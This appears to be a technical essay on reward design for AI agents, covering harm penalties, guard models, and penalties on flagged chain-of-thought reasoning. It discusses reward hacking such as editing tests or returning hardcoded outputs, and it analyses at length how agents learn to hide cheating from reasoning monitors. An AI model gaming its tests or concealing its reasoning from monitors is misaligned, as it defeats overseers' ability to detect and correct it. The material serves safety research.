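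The proposal applies step rewards to the agent's tool calls, not to what it writes about them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) finds that safety in text does not carry over to tool calls. Penalizing the reasoning text also raises separate problems.

### Penalty, constraint and gate

Suppose an agent has to repair a program on a shared server. A careful route succeeds 60% of the time and does no harm. A shortcut succeeds 90% of the time but always deletes another team's folder, which counts as a harm of 1. On a harder version of the task, the careful route's success rate drops to 20%, while the shortcut's stays at 90%. Assume for now that the grader detects every deletion.

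The simplest formula is a weighted penalty:

reward = outcome − λ × harm

With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, the shortcut earns 0.4 on average. The careful route earns more on the easier task (0.6) but less on the harder one (0.2). To favor the careful route, λ must exceed the amount the harmful action adds to the success rate, which the designer rarely knows in advance. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies, raises this objection to fixed penalties.

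In GRPO, if every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only in the λ × harm term. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels the weight λ, so it has no effect on the update. *SafeDojo* avoids this by normalizing task reward and harm separately before combining them.

A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a limit d on expected harm. The training algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier η (eta), which rises when average harm exceeds d and falls when it is below d:

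reward = outcome − η × harm

new η = old η + α × (average harm − d), but never below 0

α sets how fast the multiplier changes. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) builds this method on GRPO. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of constraint to a language model, maximizing helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a threshold.

In the example, let d be 0.05 and α be 0.1, and suppose the policy always switches at once to the route with the higher reward after the penalty. The multiplier η starts at 0, so the agent takes the shortcut, and η rises by 0.095 per round. After four rounds η is 0.38, which is more than the 0.3 that the shortcut adds to the success rate, so the agent switches to the careful route. η then falls by 0.005 per round until it is below 0.3 and the agent takes the shortcut again. In the long run, the agent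 deletes the folder in one round out of 20, which is the 5% that the limit allows.

The designer no longer has to guess the weight, because η rises past 0.7 on its own in the harder task. But the agent exceeds the limit in the early rounds, and the limit permits some harm. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in general, an agent can keep its total harm below the threshold and still violate the constraint at particular steps. Such harm may be acceptable for folders in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system), but hardly for real folders.

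A gate withholds the task reward altogether:

reward = outcome if harm is below a threshold, otherwise 0

| Formula | Easier task: careful route, shortcut | Harder task: careful route, shortcut | Behaviour that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 | Shortcut on both |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | Shortcut on the harder task |
| Constraint, d = 0.05 | Equal when η is 0.3 | Equal when η is 0.7 | Shortcut about 5% of the time |
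| Gate | 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0 | Careful route on both |

The gate works here no matter how much the shortcut helps. But it doesn't distinguish degrees of harm on either side of the threshold, so deleting one folder and wiping the disk can both earn 0. If the careful route never succeeds, every attempt earns 0 and the policy learns nothing. The gate also cancels the reward for the sound steps in a harmful attempt, whereas a penalty can apply to the harmful action alone.

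### A published gate

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, use a softer gate to train models that answer questions about images. A judge model scores each response for task success, safety, helpfulness and tool quality, and the total reward is

R = 0.1 × format + 0.2 × depth + 0.7 × semantic score

The depth term rewards longer sequences of tool calls without repetition. The semantic score depends on two thresholds, both 0.60:

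- If safety is below the threshold, the semantic score is only 0.2 × safety.
- If safety and task success both reach it, the semantic score is 0.40 × task + 0.20 × safety + 0.25 × helpfulness + 0.15 × tool quality.
- If the response is safe but fails the task, a similar weighted sum applies, with a cap of 0.6.

A response with full marks for everything else earns about 0.38 in total if it falls just below the safety threshold, and 0.94 if it reaches the threshold. Most of the 0.38 comes from format and depth, which the gate does not affect. A safe response that fails the task can earn up to 0.72, more than an unsafe response that completes it.

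This method uses the gate formula but doesn't grade selected actions. The "tools" are written operations such as checking an image or predicting harm, and the judge scores the whole response. The final reinforcement learning stage raised the share of the smaller model's responses with the top safety score from 70.8% to 84.4%, and the share with the top helpfulness score from 58.0% to 71.1%. Xu and colleagues tested the depth and tool-quality rewards separately, but every version included the gate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

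### Three designs for agents

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, put the judgment of actions into the agent's training. They label user requests and tool outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive, and the label determines what the agent must do to earn a reward:

- For a benign request, call a suitable tool without asking for confirmation.
- For a malicious request, refuse and call no tool.
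- For a sensitive request or a malicious tool output, ask the user first and continue only if the answer is yes.

During training, the simulated user answers yes or no at random, so the agent has to learn to follow the answer. In one example, an administrator asks the trained agent to remove a folder of temporary files. The agent notes that deletion is irreversible and asks for approval.

On the researchers' own test of malicious requests, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 5.6 to 99.2, but its accuracy on BFCL, a standard benchmark of tool use, fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only four points on BFCL, but about 20 on a second version of the benchmark. A likely reason for these losses is that the reward for a benign request depends on whether the tool call is well formed, not on whether the task succeeds. The experiment shows that an agent can learn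 when to refuse or ask, but not that an outcome reward preserves its ability to complete tasks.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and add a separate guard model that reads the request, the history and the proposed tool call before the call runs. The guard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call follows from a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has planted in the agent's input), and whether the call is safe. The researchers train the guard with reinforcement learning, using a reward that starts at 1 and falls by 1/3 for each wrong judgment.

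If the guard flags a call, it returns an explanation, and the agent can try something else. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, this reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised the share of legitimate tasks it completed from 26.9% to 42.8%. Stopping the agent whenever the same guard flagged a call gave similar protection, but the agent completed only 20.8% of its legitimate tasks. With another agent and benchmark, 26.0% of attacks succeeded when the agent saw only a safety rating, compared with 7.0% when it saw the guard's full output, including the explanation. The guard doesn't change the agent itself, which would probably propose the same unsafe calls again if the guard were removed.

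In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) include safety in a score for the whole attempt, with no step labels and no separate outcome reward. Their agent plans, writes an optional safety check, and then either calls a tool or refuses. It makes four attempts at each task, and a judge model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so each attempt gets between 0 and 3 points. The final score adds a format reward and subtracts a length penalty.

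The effects of training varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a benchmark of malicious tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09, with scores ranging from 0.03 to 0.15 across six repeat runs. Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The policy also determines when to write a safety check. After training, Qwen2.5 wrote one on 72% of turns and Qwen3-4B on 0.1%, because Qwen3-4B kept its safety reasoning inside its ordinary thinking. *RUBAS* (2026) likewise scores complete attempts, with separate scores for tool use, the details of each call, the final response and helpfulness.

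| Design | Where the judgment of a step acts | Task success in the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | In training, through rules for each type of situation | Not checked, only a well-formed call |
| Mou and colleagues | At run time only | No training of the agent |
| Agarwal and colleagues | In training, within a score for the whole attempt | Only through the judge's preference |

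None of the three combines an outcome reward with penalties for dangerous actions only. *SafeDojo* keeps task reward and harm separate, as the proposal requires, but it studies robots and uses one harm total per attempt. The evidence therefore supports only parts of the proposal so far.

### A danger hidden in an unfamiliar plan

Suppose an agent must reduce a database's storage costs. It replaces the detailed records with summaries in an unusual format and checks that every report still works. Then it cuts backup retention from 30 days to one. This last tool call only changes a setting, and the outcome check passes because the reports work and the costs fall. But the call destroys the last copies of the original records, and only someone who understands the new format would notice that the summaries can't reproduce them.

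A selection rule based on a list of dangerous tools would probably leave this call ungraded. If the rule did select it, the grader would still have to understand the plan. Suppose the rule selects such actions 40% of the time, and the grader then recognises 90% of the harm. The scheme detects only 36% of the harm overall, which changes the earlier example considerably:

- With the penalty, the shortcut on the easier task now earns 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.72, more than the careful route's 0.6.
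- With the constraint, a 5% limit on detected harm allows about 14% actual harm.
- With the gate, the shortcut earns 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58 on average. The careful route barely wins on the easier task and loses on the harder one.

A heavier penalty can make up for occasional misses, but not for a kind of harm that the rule never selects, which the policy then has an incentive to prefer.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests guards for business agents on this distinction. It reports separately how much risk a guard lets through when the action reveals the danger and when the danger depends on the system's state. It also runs each guard on matched harmless cases, where any blocking, rewriting or escalation counts as a false alarm. Without these cases, a guard could score well by flagging every settings change.

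### Harm from individually harmless actions

*SciTrace* (2026) describes an agent that searches a database of pathogen genomes, looks up the genes behind antibiotic resistance, and then requests a prediction of a protein's structure. A monitor approved each call separately, but the calls are dangerous in combination. In 18 biology tasks and 16 chemistry tasks, the monitor approved every call, but a judge of the whole run found it unsafe.

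The problem is also common in ordinary work. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in project workspaces and found that sequences of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21.0% of effective runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% across models.

If three calls each get a harm grade of 0, their sum is 0 however dangerous the combination is. The general formula can represent such harm only if a step's grade depends on the steps before it. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a defence based on hand-written rules for single calls missed these attacks because each call satisfied its rule. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) also finds isolated judgments insufficient and proposes letting accumulated risk shape the agent's next action.

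Access to the history helps but doesn't solve the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that reads the context along with the proposed action. The guard missed 268 dangers, 47 of which involved risk that spread over several steps.

There is also the question of which action to penalise. A penalty on the whole pathogen run would discourage the database search too, although many legitimate projects begin with one. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, offer a way to locate the penalty. They mark three points in each unsafe run: where the risk first becomes visible, where an action violates the policy, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. They use these points to train a monitor:

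| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Last step that can prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The monitor therefore loses reward if it stops a harmless search too early. A designer could use the same marks to decide which steps to penalize when training the agent, although Gu and colleagues train only the monitor.

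### Selecting by consequence

One way to handle both hard cases is to select actions by their possible consequences instead of their appearance. The backup change then qualifies because it could make data unrecoverable, and the protein prediction qualifies because of what it would make possible after the two searches. *SafeMCP* (2026) similarly trains a guard to predict the state after an action, judge whether that state is safe, and name the tools that could cause harm later. The reward counts both the dangerous tools the guard misses and the safe ones it removes.

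Predicting consequences is hard for the same reason that grading is, because a model that can't interpret the compressed format may predict that the reports will still work and flag no danger. A simpler version selects actions by properties that require less knowledge of the plan, such as whether the agent can undo the action, whether data leaves the system, or whether the agent gains new permissions. This would select the change to the backups without any knowledge of the format, but also every routine change to a retention period. The grader would still need to investigate what the backups contain.

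Simulating an agent's future steps also takes time. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* recreated a method that simulates three possible futures, each two steps long, before every action. This added about 6.7 seconds per step, on top of the 3.9 seconds the agent's own step took. Reading risk from the agent's internal activity added at most 0.56 seconds.

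The larger cost is false alarms. Gu and colleagues compared monitors on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, which judge whole runs, missed the fewest dangers but flagged most of the safe runs:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| Gu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
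| Gu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| *StepGuard* | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Mou and colleagues' guard | 39.4% | 24.2% |

If 20 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter monitor catches about 16 of them and flags about 247 safe ones, so only about 6% of its alarms are real. Some false alarms come from judging actions by appearance, since 43.6% of those in the *StepGuard* analysis were harmless uses of sensitive tools. *SciTrace*, which checks the whole history, detected between 64.3% and 83% of dangers, depending on the field, and direct refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points because the agent often found a safe alternative.

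In *AgentGuard* (2026), guardrails for a coding agent prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs, but in 55 runs the agent left some harmless work undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a statistical guarantee on missed dangers may require a guard to block every action. The guarantee also assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent does next. That assumption fails when the agent learns from its penalties, so error rates measured on earlier runs may no longer apply.

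False alarms during training can also discourage sound new methods. Suppose a familiar, harmless method succeeds 60% of the time and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of its attempts. A new method, also harmless, succeeds 80% of the time, but the monitor flags 40% of its attempts. If every flag sets the reward to zero, the familiar method averages 0.57 and the new one 0.48. If a flag instead triggers a review, and the reward is withheld only when the reviewer confirms harm, the new method keeps its full 0.8. The reviewer then has to check 40% of the new method's attempts and be able to understand them.

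## Penalties on flagged reasoning

Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do. A monitor, usually another language model, can therefore read the chain of thought and lower the reward when it flags a passage, such as a plan to get around a program's tests. In the general formula, g_t is 1 for a flagged passage and 0 elsewhere, and s_t is −1.

Penalizing flagged reasoning can catch a plan that never shows up as a suspicious tool call. It looks like a natural extension of penalties on harmful actions, but an agent can change its text much more easily than its behavior. If the grader notices every deleted folder, the agent can escape a penalty for deletions only by deleting fewer folders, whereas it can escape a penalty for writing about a deletion by leaving out the sentence and still deleting the folder.

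### Two ways to lower the penalty

If the monitor raises no false alarms, the expected penalty for an attempt is

λ × P(misconduct) × P(flag given misconduct)

Training can lower this by making misconduct rarer, which is the aim, or by making flags rarer when misconduct occurs. In the earlier shared-server example, with success rates of 60% for the careful route and 90% for the folder-deleting shortcut, and with λ at 1, three possible policies compare as follows:

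| Policy | P(misconduct) | P(flag given misconduct) | Attempts flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 45% | 0.30 |
| Less misconduct | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9% | 0.54 |
| Same misconduct, fewer flags | 0.50 | 0.18 | 9% | 0.66 |

A developer who only counts flags would see the same improvement in both trained policies. The policy that still misbehaves half the time earns more reward, because the shortcut it uses succeeds more often.

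Write m for the probability of misconduct, q for the probability of a flag given misconduct, and b for what misconduct adds to the success rate, here 0.3. Then

average reward = 0.6 + b × m − λ × m × q

The slope of the reward with respect to m is b − λq, so more misconduct raises the reward whenever q is below b/λ, which is 30% here. The slope with respect to q is −λm, so lowering q raises the reward whenever there is any misconduct. Tripling the penalty λ lowers the threshold from 30% to 10%, but it also triples the reward gained from a given drop in q.

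The policy's starting point determines which route's probability falls first. Suppose the policy takes the careful route in 50% of attempts, the shortcut while openly stating its plan in 49%, and the shortcut without writing anything the monitor would flag in 1%. Their average rewards are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.9, respectively. In a common idealization of reinforcement learning, each route's share is multiplied by e^(reward × t), where t is the amount of training, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%.

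| Training t | Careful | Open shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Misconduct that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 98% |
| 5 | 89% | 3% | 8% | 25% |
| 10 | 71% | 0.1% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 36% | about 0 | 64% | about 0 |

With the penalty, misconduct falls from 50% to 11% by t = 5, but by t = 15 it has risen above its starting level and the monitor flags none of it. Without the penalty, misconduct would have reached 82% at t = 5 and 99% at t = 15, but the monitor would still have flagged 98% of it. The penalty therefore reduces misconduct here, but the monitor loses nearly all its ability to detect what remains.

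The example assumes that the hidden shortcut works as well as the open one. If the shortcut succeeds less than 60% of the time when the agent doesn't write out its plan, training eventually favors the careful route. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a model can do without writing out its plan.

### OpenAI's experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known test of this scheme in 2025, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first showed that the monitor was useful. While OpenAI's most advanced model at the time was training on coding tasks, an older model, GPT-4o, looked for attempts to pass the tests without doing the work. For two widespread tricks that were easy to identify afterwards, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it read the chain of thought as well as the actions, but only 60%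 when it saw just the actions and outputs. Precision was similar, at 77% and 81% respectively.

The researchers then added the monitor to the reward, this time for a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measured cheating independently of the monitor. A developer would rarely have such a measure in practice.

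The baseline agent earned its reward only for passing the tests. It cheated more and more as training went on, but did so openly in its chain of thought, and about halfway through training a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. The second agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag, so a flag removed the reward for the whole attempt. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated less, but it still cheated at a fairly high rate. The share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero, and its chains of thought now read like ordinary work on the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a summary of the findings, states that the penalty does not stop most of the misbehavior.

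Training against the monitor does help at low optimization pressure. Baker and colleagues compared it with using the monitor only as a filter, where the agent samples solutions until the monitor accepts one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalized agent gave more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalized agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the baseline agent often couldn't produce a single acceptable solution in 32 tries, though a developer would at least notice this failure.

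Stopping training before the model starts hiding its cheating requires a separate measure of how often it cheats. Baker and colleagues could have stopped in time because they knew which attempts cheated. With harder tasks and subtler cheating, there may be no such measure. The monitor's flags can't replace it, because they fall whether the model cheats less or hides its cheating better.

Two caveats apply to the near-zero figure. The monitor saw only the reasoning, and the researchers note that a monitor that also saw the actions would catch hacks this simple. They also expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, at least for now. Still, the result undermines part of the traditional case for step supervision. Ought and others favored grading the process because it keeps the reasoning open to inspection, but here a form of process grading made the reasoning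 less informative. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping strong pressure off the chain of thought and accepting some loss of performance or extra expense, which they call a monitorability tax. They also raise, as an open question, the possibility of supervising only part of the chain of thought, a version of selective step supervision.

### Which grades conflict with the outcome

Some grades on reasoning give the policy no incentive to hide anything. Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) classify pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the output, as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites that work for the finding that chains of thought can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict.

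The sign of b in the formula above gives a simple way to see why conflict should matter. Let b now be what the penalized reasoning, and whatever the agent does as a result of it, adds to the success rate. These success rates are invented:

| Relation to the outcome reward | What the grader penalizes | Success with it | Success without it | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | An arithmetic slip | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
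| Orthogonal | Slang | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| In conflict | A plan to use the shortcut | 90% | 60% | +0.3 |

The outcome reward pushes the policy to make fewer arithmetic slips, even if the grader misses all of them. The incentive to lower q is proportional to m, so it shrinks as m falls. Only the penalty discourages slang, but slang exists only in the text, so once it is gone there is nothing left to hide. The two rewards conflict only in the case of the shortcut, where the policy can satisfy both by writing reasoning that doesn't match what it does.

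Most of the correctness grades in earlier sections belong in the first row. VPPO penalizes a wrong solution from its first error onwards, and that error is usually what made the answer wrong. A policy that responds by reasoning correctly gets both rewards.

The fit is looser when a grader disapproves of reasoning that still reaches the right answer. In the solution to the face-mask problem, the nonsense phrase "2 days in a day" does the answer no harm, so the policy can get a better grade by dropping the phrase and writing 6 × 2 = 12 with no reason given. That may be tidier, but the reasoning hasn't improved. The problem is worse when the grader marks down a sound method it doesn't recognize. If that method succeeds more often than the familiar one, b is positive, and the policy has an incentive to present the new method as something more conventional. The conflict then comes from the grader's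 ignorance, not misconduct. Leaving such steps ungraded removes this incentive, which is a point in favor of exempting them.

Penalties on thoughts about a profitable shortcut conflict with the outcome reward almost by definition, because a shortcut that didn't pay would die out without them. (The conflict disappears if the developer fixes the tests so that the shortcut no longer works.)

In selective schemes, it also matters where the penalty lands. Suppose a group has four attempts. Two take the shortcut, succeed and get flagged, one careful attempt succeeds, and one careful attempt fails. With λ at 1, there are two natural ways to apply the penalty:

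| Part of the attempt | Penalty lowers the whole attempt's reward | Penalty applies only to the flagged passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged passage | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Shortcut itself | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Careful success | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Careful failure | −0.58 | −1.73 |

In the first version, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and GRPO discourages the shortcut along with the plan. In the second, GRPO computes advantages from the outcomes alone and then subtracts 1 from the advantage of the flagged passage, so training discourages the passage but encourages the shortcut that follows it. The shortcut may still become rarer if it depends on the passage, but the policy can unlearn that dependence. Precise credit assignment was the main attraction of step rewards in mathematics, but here it makes matters worse because the shortcut is still encouraged. Baker and colleagues used a gate on the whole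 attempt, and their agent still learned to conceal its plans, so a penalty on the passage alone would presumably do no better.

### Losing monitorability without a penalty

The baseline in Baker's experiment suggests that an outcome reward on its own leaves the chain of thought readable. Yan and Hewitt find that this isn't always so. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with one reward that matched the instructions and one that didn't:

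- The prompt sets a word limit, and the faulty reward pays for exceeding it.
- The model scores two responses that people liked equally, and the faulty reward pays for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- The model solves coding problems, and the faulty reward pays for passing some of the tests but not all of them.

Neither reward depended on the reasoning. Models trained on the faulty reward hacked it in 87% of attempts on average, while models trained on the correct reward produced such outputs in 5%. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts. In the two-probability formula, m rose to 0.87 while q was about 0.18, with no penalty on either. The models mostly kept reasoning about the task as the prompt described it, but their outputs did something else.

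Yan and Hewitt score how well a monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on. The score is the share of attempts by wrongly trained models that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of attempts by correctly trained models that it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. The average was 0.17, because the monitor rarely flagged anything. A second measure, from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, tests whether the monitor flags the hacks themselves, and allows for hacks that would have happened anyway. One model hacked the coding task 67% of the time after faulty training and 15% after correct training, so (0.67 − 0.15)/0.67, or 78%, of its hacks are attributed to the faulty reward, and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets full credit for detection. The average on this measure was 0.13.

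One likely reason Baker's baseline was so much more open is that editing tests in an unfamiliar codebase takes some planning, while writing too much or preferring Gemini takes almost none. The faulty rewards were also unusually perverse, because they gave a fully correct program no reward, whereas ordinary bad tests let some wrong programs through. The result is best taken as a demonstration that an ungraded chain of thought can become uninformative, and it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

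Two remedies put the opposite pressure on the reasoning. In the first, Yan and Hewitt show a language model some attempts along with their rewards and have it guess what the reward favors, so no one needs to know the hack in advance. They keep the guess that most helps an untrained model score well and include it in the prompts during training. The trained models then mention the real incentive in their reasoning, and monitorability rises by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

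Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the chain of thought for being informative about the output. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output given reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a policy misbehaves half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether it will. Reasoning that always reveals the plan removes the whole bit, and reasoning that looks the same either way removes none. The method uses no monitor or labels, and it improved monitorability in all three cases of damage that Bakker and Anwar tried, including a model that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. At least some of the harm is therefore reversible. The result also means that a complete ban on rewarding the chain of thought would rule out some useful training,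 because the harm comes from rewards that make the text less informative. But the objective covers the output in general, and a chain of thought can reveal a lot about an answer while omitting the one fact that a monitor needs.

### When OpenAI graded chains of thought by accident

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally been applying some pressure of this kind, because the language models that graded some of its reinforcement learning could see the chain of thought. It found this with a new automatic system that searches training runs for such errors. Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report. According to their published assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models involved.

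This was much weaker than the pressure in Baker's experiment. The graders could see the reasoning, but their scores may hardly have depended on it. OpenAI concluded that the training was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability, and gave two main reasons:

1. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores.
2. The models' score on the monitorability tests of Guan and colleagues stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

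In its review, Redwood Research mostly agrees. It estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing the models. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect. The remaining 20% is concern about effects too small or too specific for these tests to find.

The first reason relies on a comparison that can't detect small effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If slightly different prompts cause 3% of verdicts to differ, that variation would hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. Even an effect that small could add up over a frontier training run. Redwood guesses that such a run uses ten trillion tokens in all, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens' worth of training against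 the chain of thought.

The second reason may not rule out a change in something rare. In Redwood's example, a model mentions a misaligned goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million of all attempts, and a grader penalizes it each time. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before, and its monitorability score wouldn't change. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the training suppressed this sort of admission.

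Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt by the model to do something harmful. But developers would miss earlier evidence that the model had bad goals. The problem could also spread to newer models, since OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of older ones.

OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties the researchers examined. All but one of these experiments put more samples under pressure than the accident did for any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that other properties may change at a different rate, in particular how often a model admits to something it rarely mentions.

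Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes, near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

### How much sparseness helps

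A penalty can be sparse in two quite different ways, and the difference matters for selective schemes.

The monitor may check only a random share of attempts. If it checks 1.5% of them in the shared-server example, the average penalty for an open shortcut falls by a factor of 67, from 1 to 0.015. The open shortcut then earns 0.885 on average and the hidden version earns 0.9. The hidden version now needs 67 times as much training to catch up with the open one, but the penalty no longer deters the shortcut, because both versions earn far more than the careful route's 0.6. Making each penalty 67 times heavier restores the deterrence and, on average, the incentive to conceal.

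Alternatively, the monitor may read everything and flag only a rare kind of thought. Such a penalty affects very few attempts, so it trains the policy as a whole very little, but it penalizes nearly every instance of that thought. GRPO can amplify the penalty because, as with penalties on harmful actions, λ cancels out when every attempt in a group succeeds. If the monitor flags one attempt in a group of eight successful ones, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 however small λ is. Redwood's example of the rarely mentioned goal fits this pattern, as does a scheme that penalizes only the most alarming passages.

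The evidence doesn't yet show at what point penalizing reasoning becomes dangerous. In Baker's experiment, the penalty applied to every attempt, on tasks where cheating earned high rewards, and monitorability collapsed. In OpenAI's accident, a small share of attempts went to a grader that seems to have responded little to the reasoning, and nobody found a clear loss of monitorability. The cases also differ in how strongly the grader responded, whether the rewards conflicted, and which model was trained, so the different outcomes can't be attributed to the share of attempts alone. Redwood assumes as a rough rule that the effect scales in proportion, so a grader with a ten-thousandth of the influence has the same effect over a whole run as a full-strength grader has over a ten-thousandth of the run. Redwood acknowledges in its review that there is little evidence either way. Applying the rule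 also requires knowing how much reinforcement learning the model went through, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI has kept its policy of not putting direct pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Korbak, Carroll, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI restated it in March 2026 in a report on how well models can control what their chains of thought contain. They judged that this ability was still too limited to be a major risk to monitorability, but warned that direct pressure could degrade monitorability anyway. The policy makes sense because a developer who skips the penalty loses some performance but can still see misconduct, while one who penalizes too heavily may be unable to detect it.

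The safe amount of pressure is probably shrinking too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks similar properties in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In the shared-server example, both changes OpenAI found would make the hidden shortcut more common at the start or more likely to succeed. A penalty could therefore make a later model significantly harder to monitor even if it had no such effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

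## How faults can pass through unreviewed steps, and what random checks add

Leaving reasoning ungraded removes the incentive to hide it, but training still changes it. Under GRPO's outcome reward, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, an ungraded step receives the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. When the final result earns an above-average reward, training therefore reinforces the step, including any fault in it.

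### Outcome rewards train exempt steps too

The argument that this makes faults more common goes as follows:

1. The outcome check sometimes passes an attempt that contains a fault.
2. The policy can put the fault in a step that the selection rule exempts.
3. Attempts with the fault earn a higher average reward than attempts without it.
4. So training makes the fault more common, and no grader penalizes it.

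Take a coding agent whose graders look only at deletions, network calls and changes to permissions. The agent can write a program that solves the problem, or one that just returns the outputs the tests expect. Writing the second kind of program is an ordinary edit, so nobody grades it. Suppose four attempts in a group of eight have such a fault and six of the eight pass. A pass then has an advantage of +0.58 and a failure −1.73, and the effect on the fault depends on which attempts passed:

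| Effect of the fault on the outcome | Sound attempts that pass, of 4 | Faulty attempts that pass, of 4 | Average advantage of the faulty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2 | 4 | +0.58 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hurts | 4 | 2 | −0.58 |

Each premise can fail. A formal proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so a fault in the exploratory reasoning can't produce a false theorem. The policy can't commit a fault in an exempt step if every form of that fault is subject to grading, for example because the agent can reach the network only through a tool whose calls are always graded. Training also can't reinforce a fault that the policy never tries.

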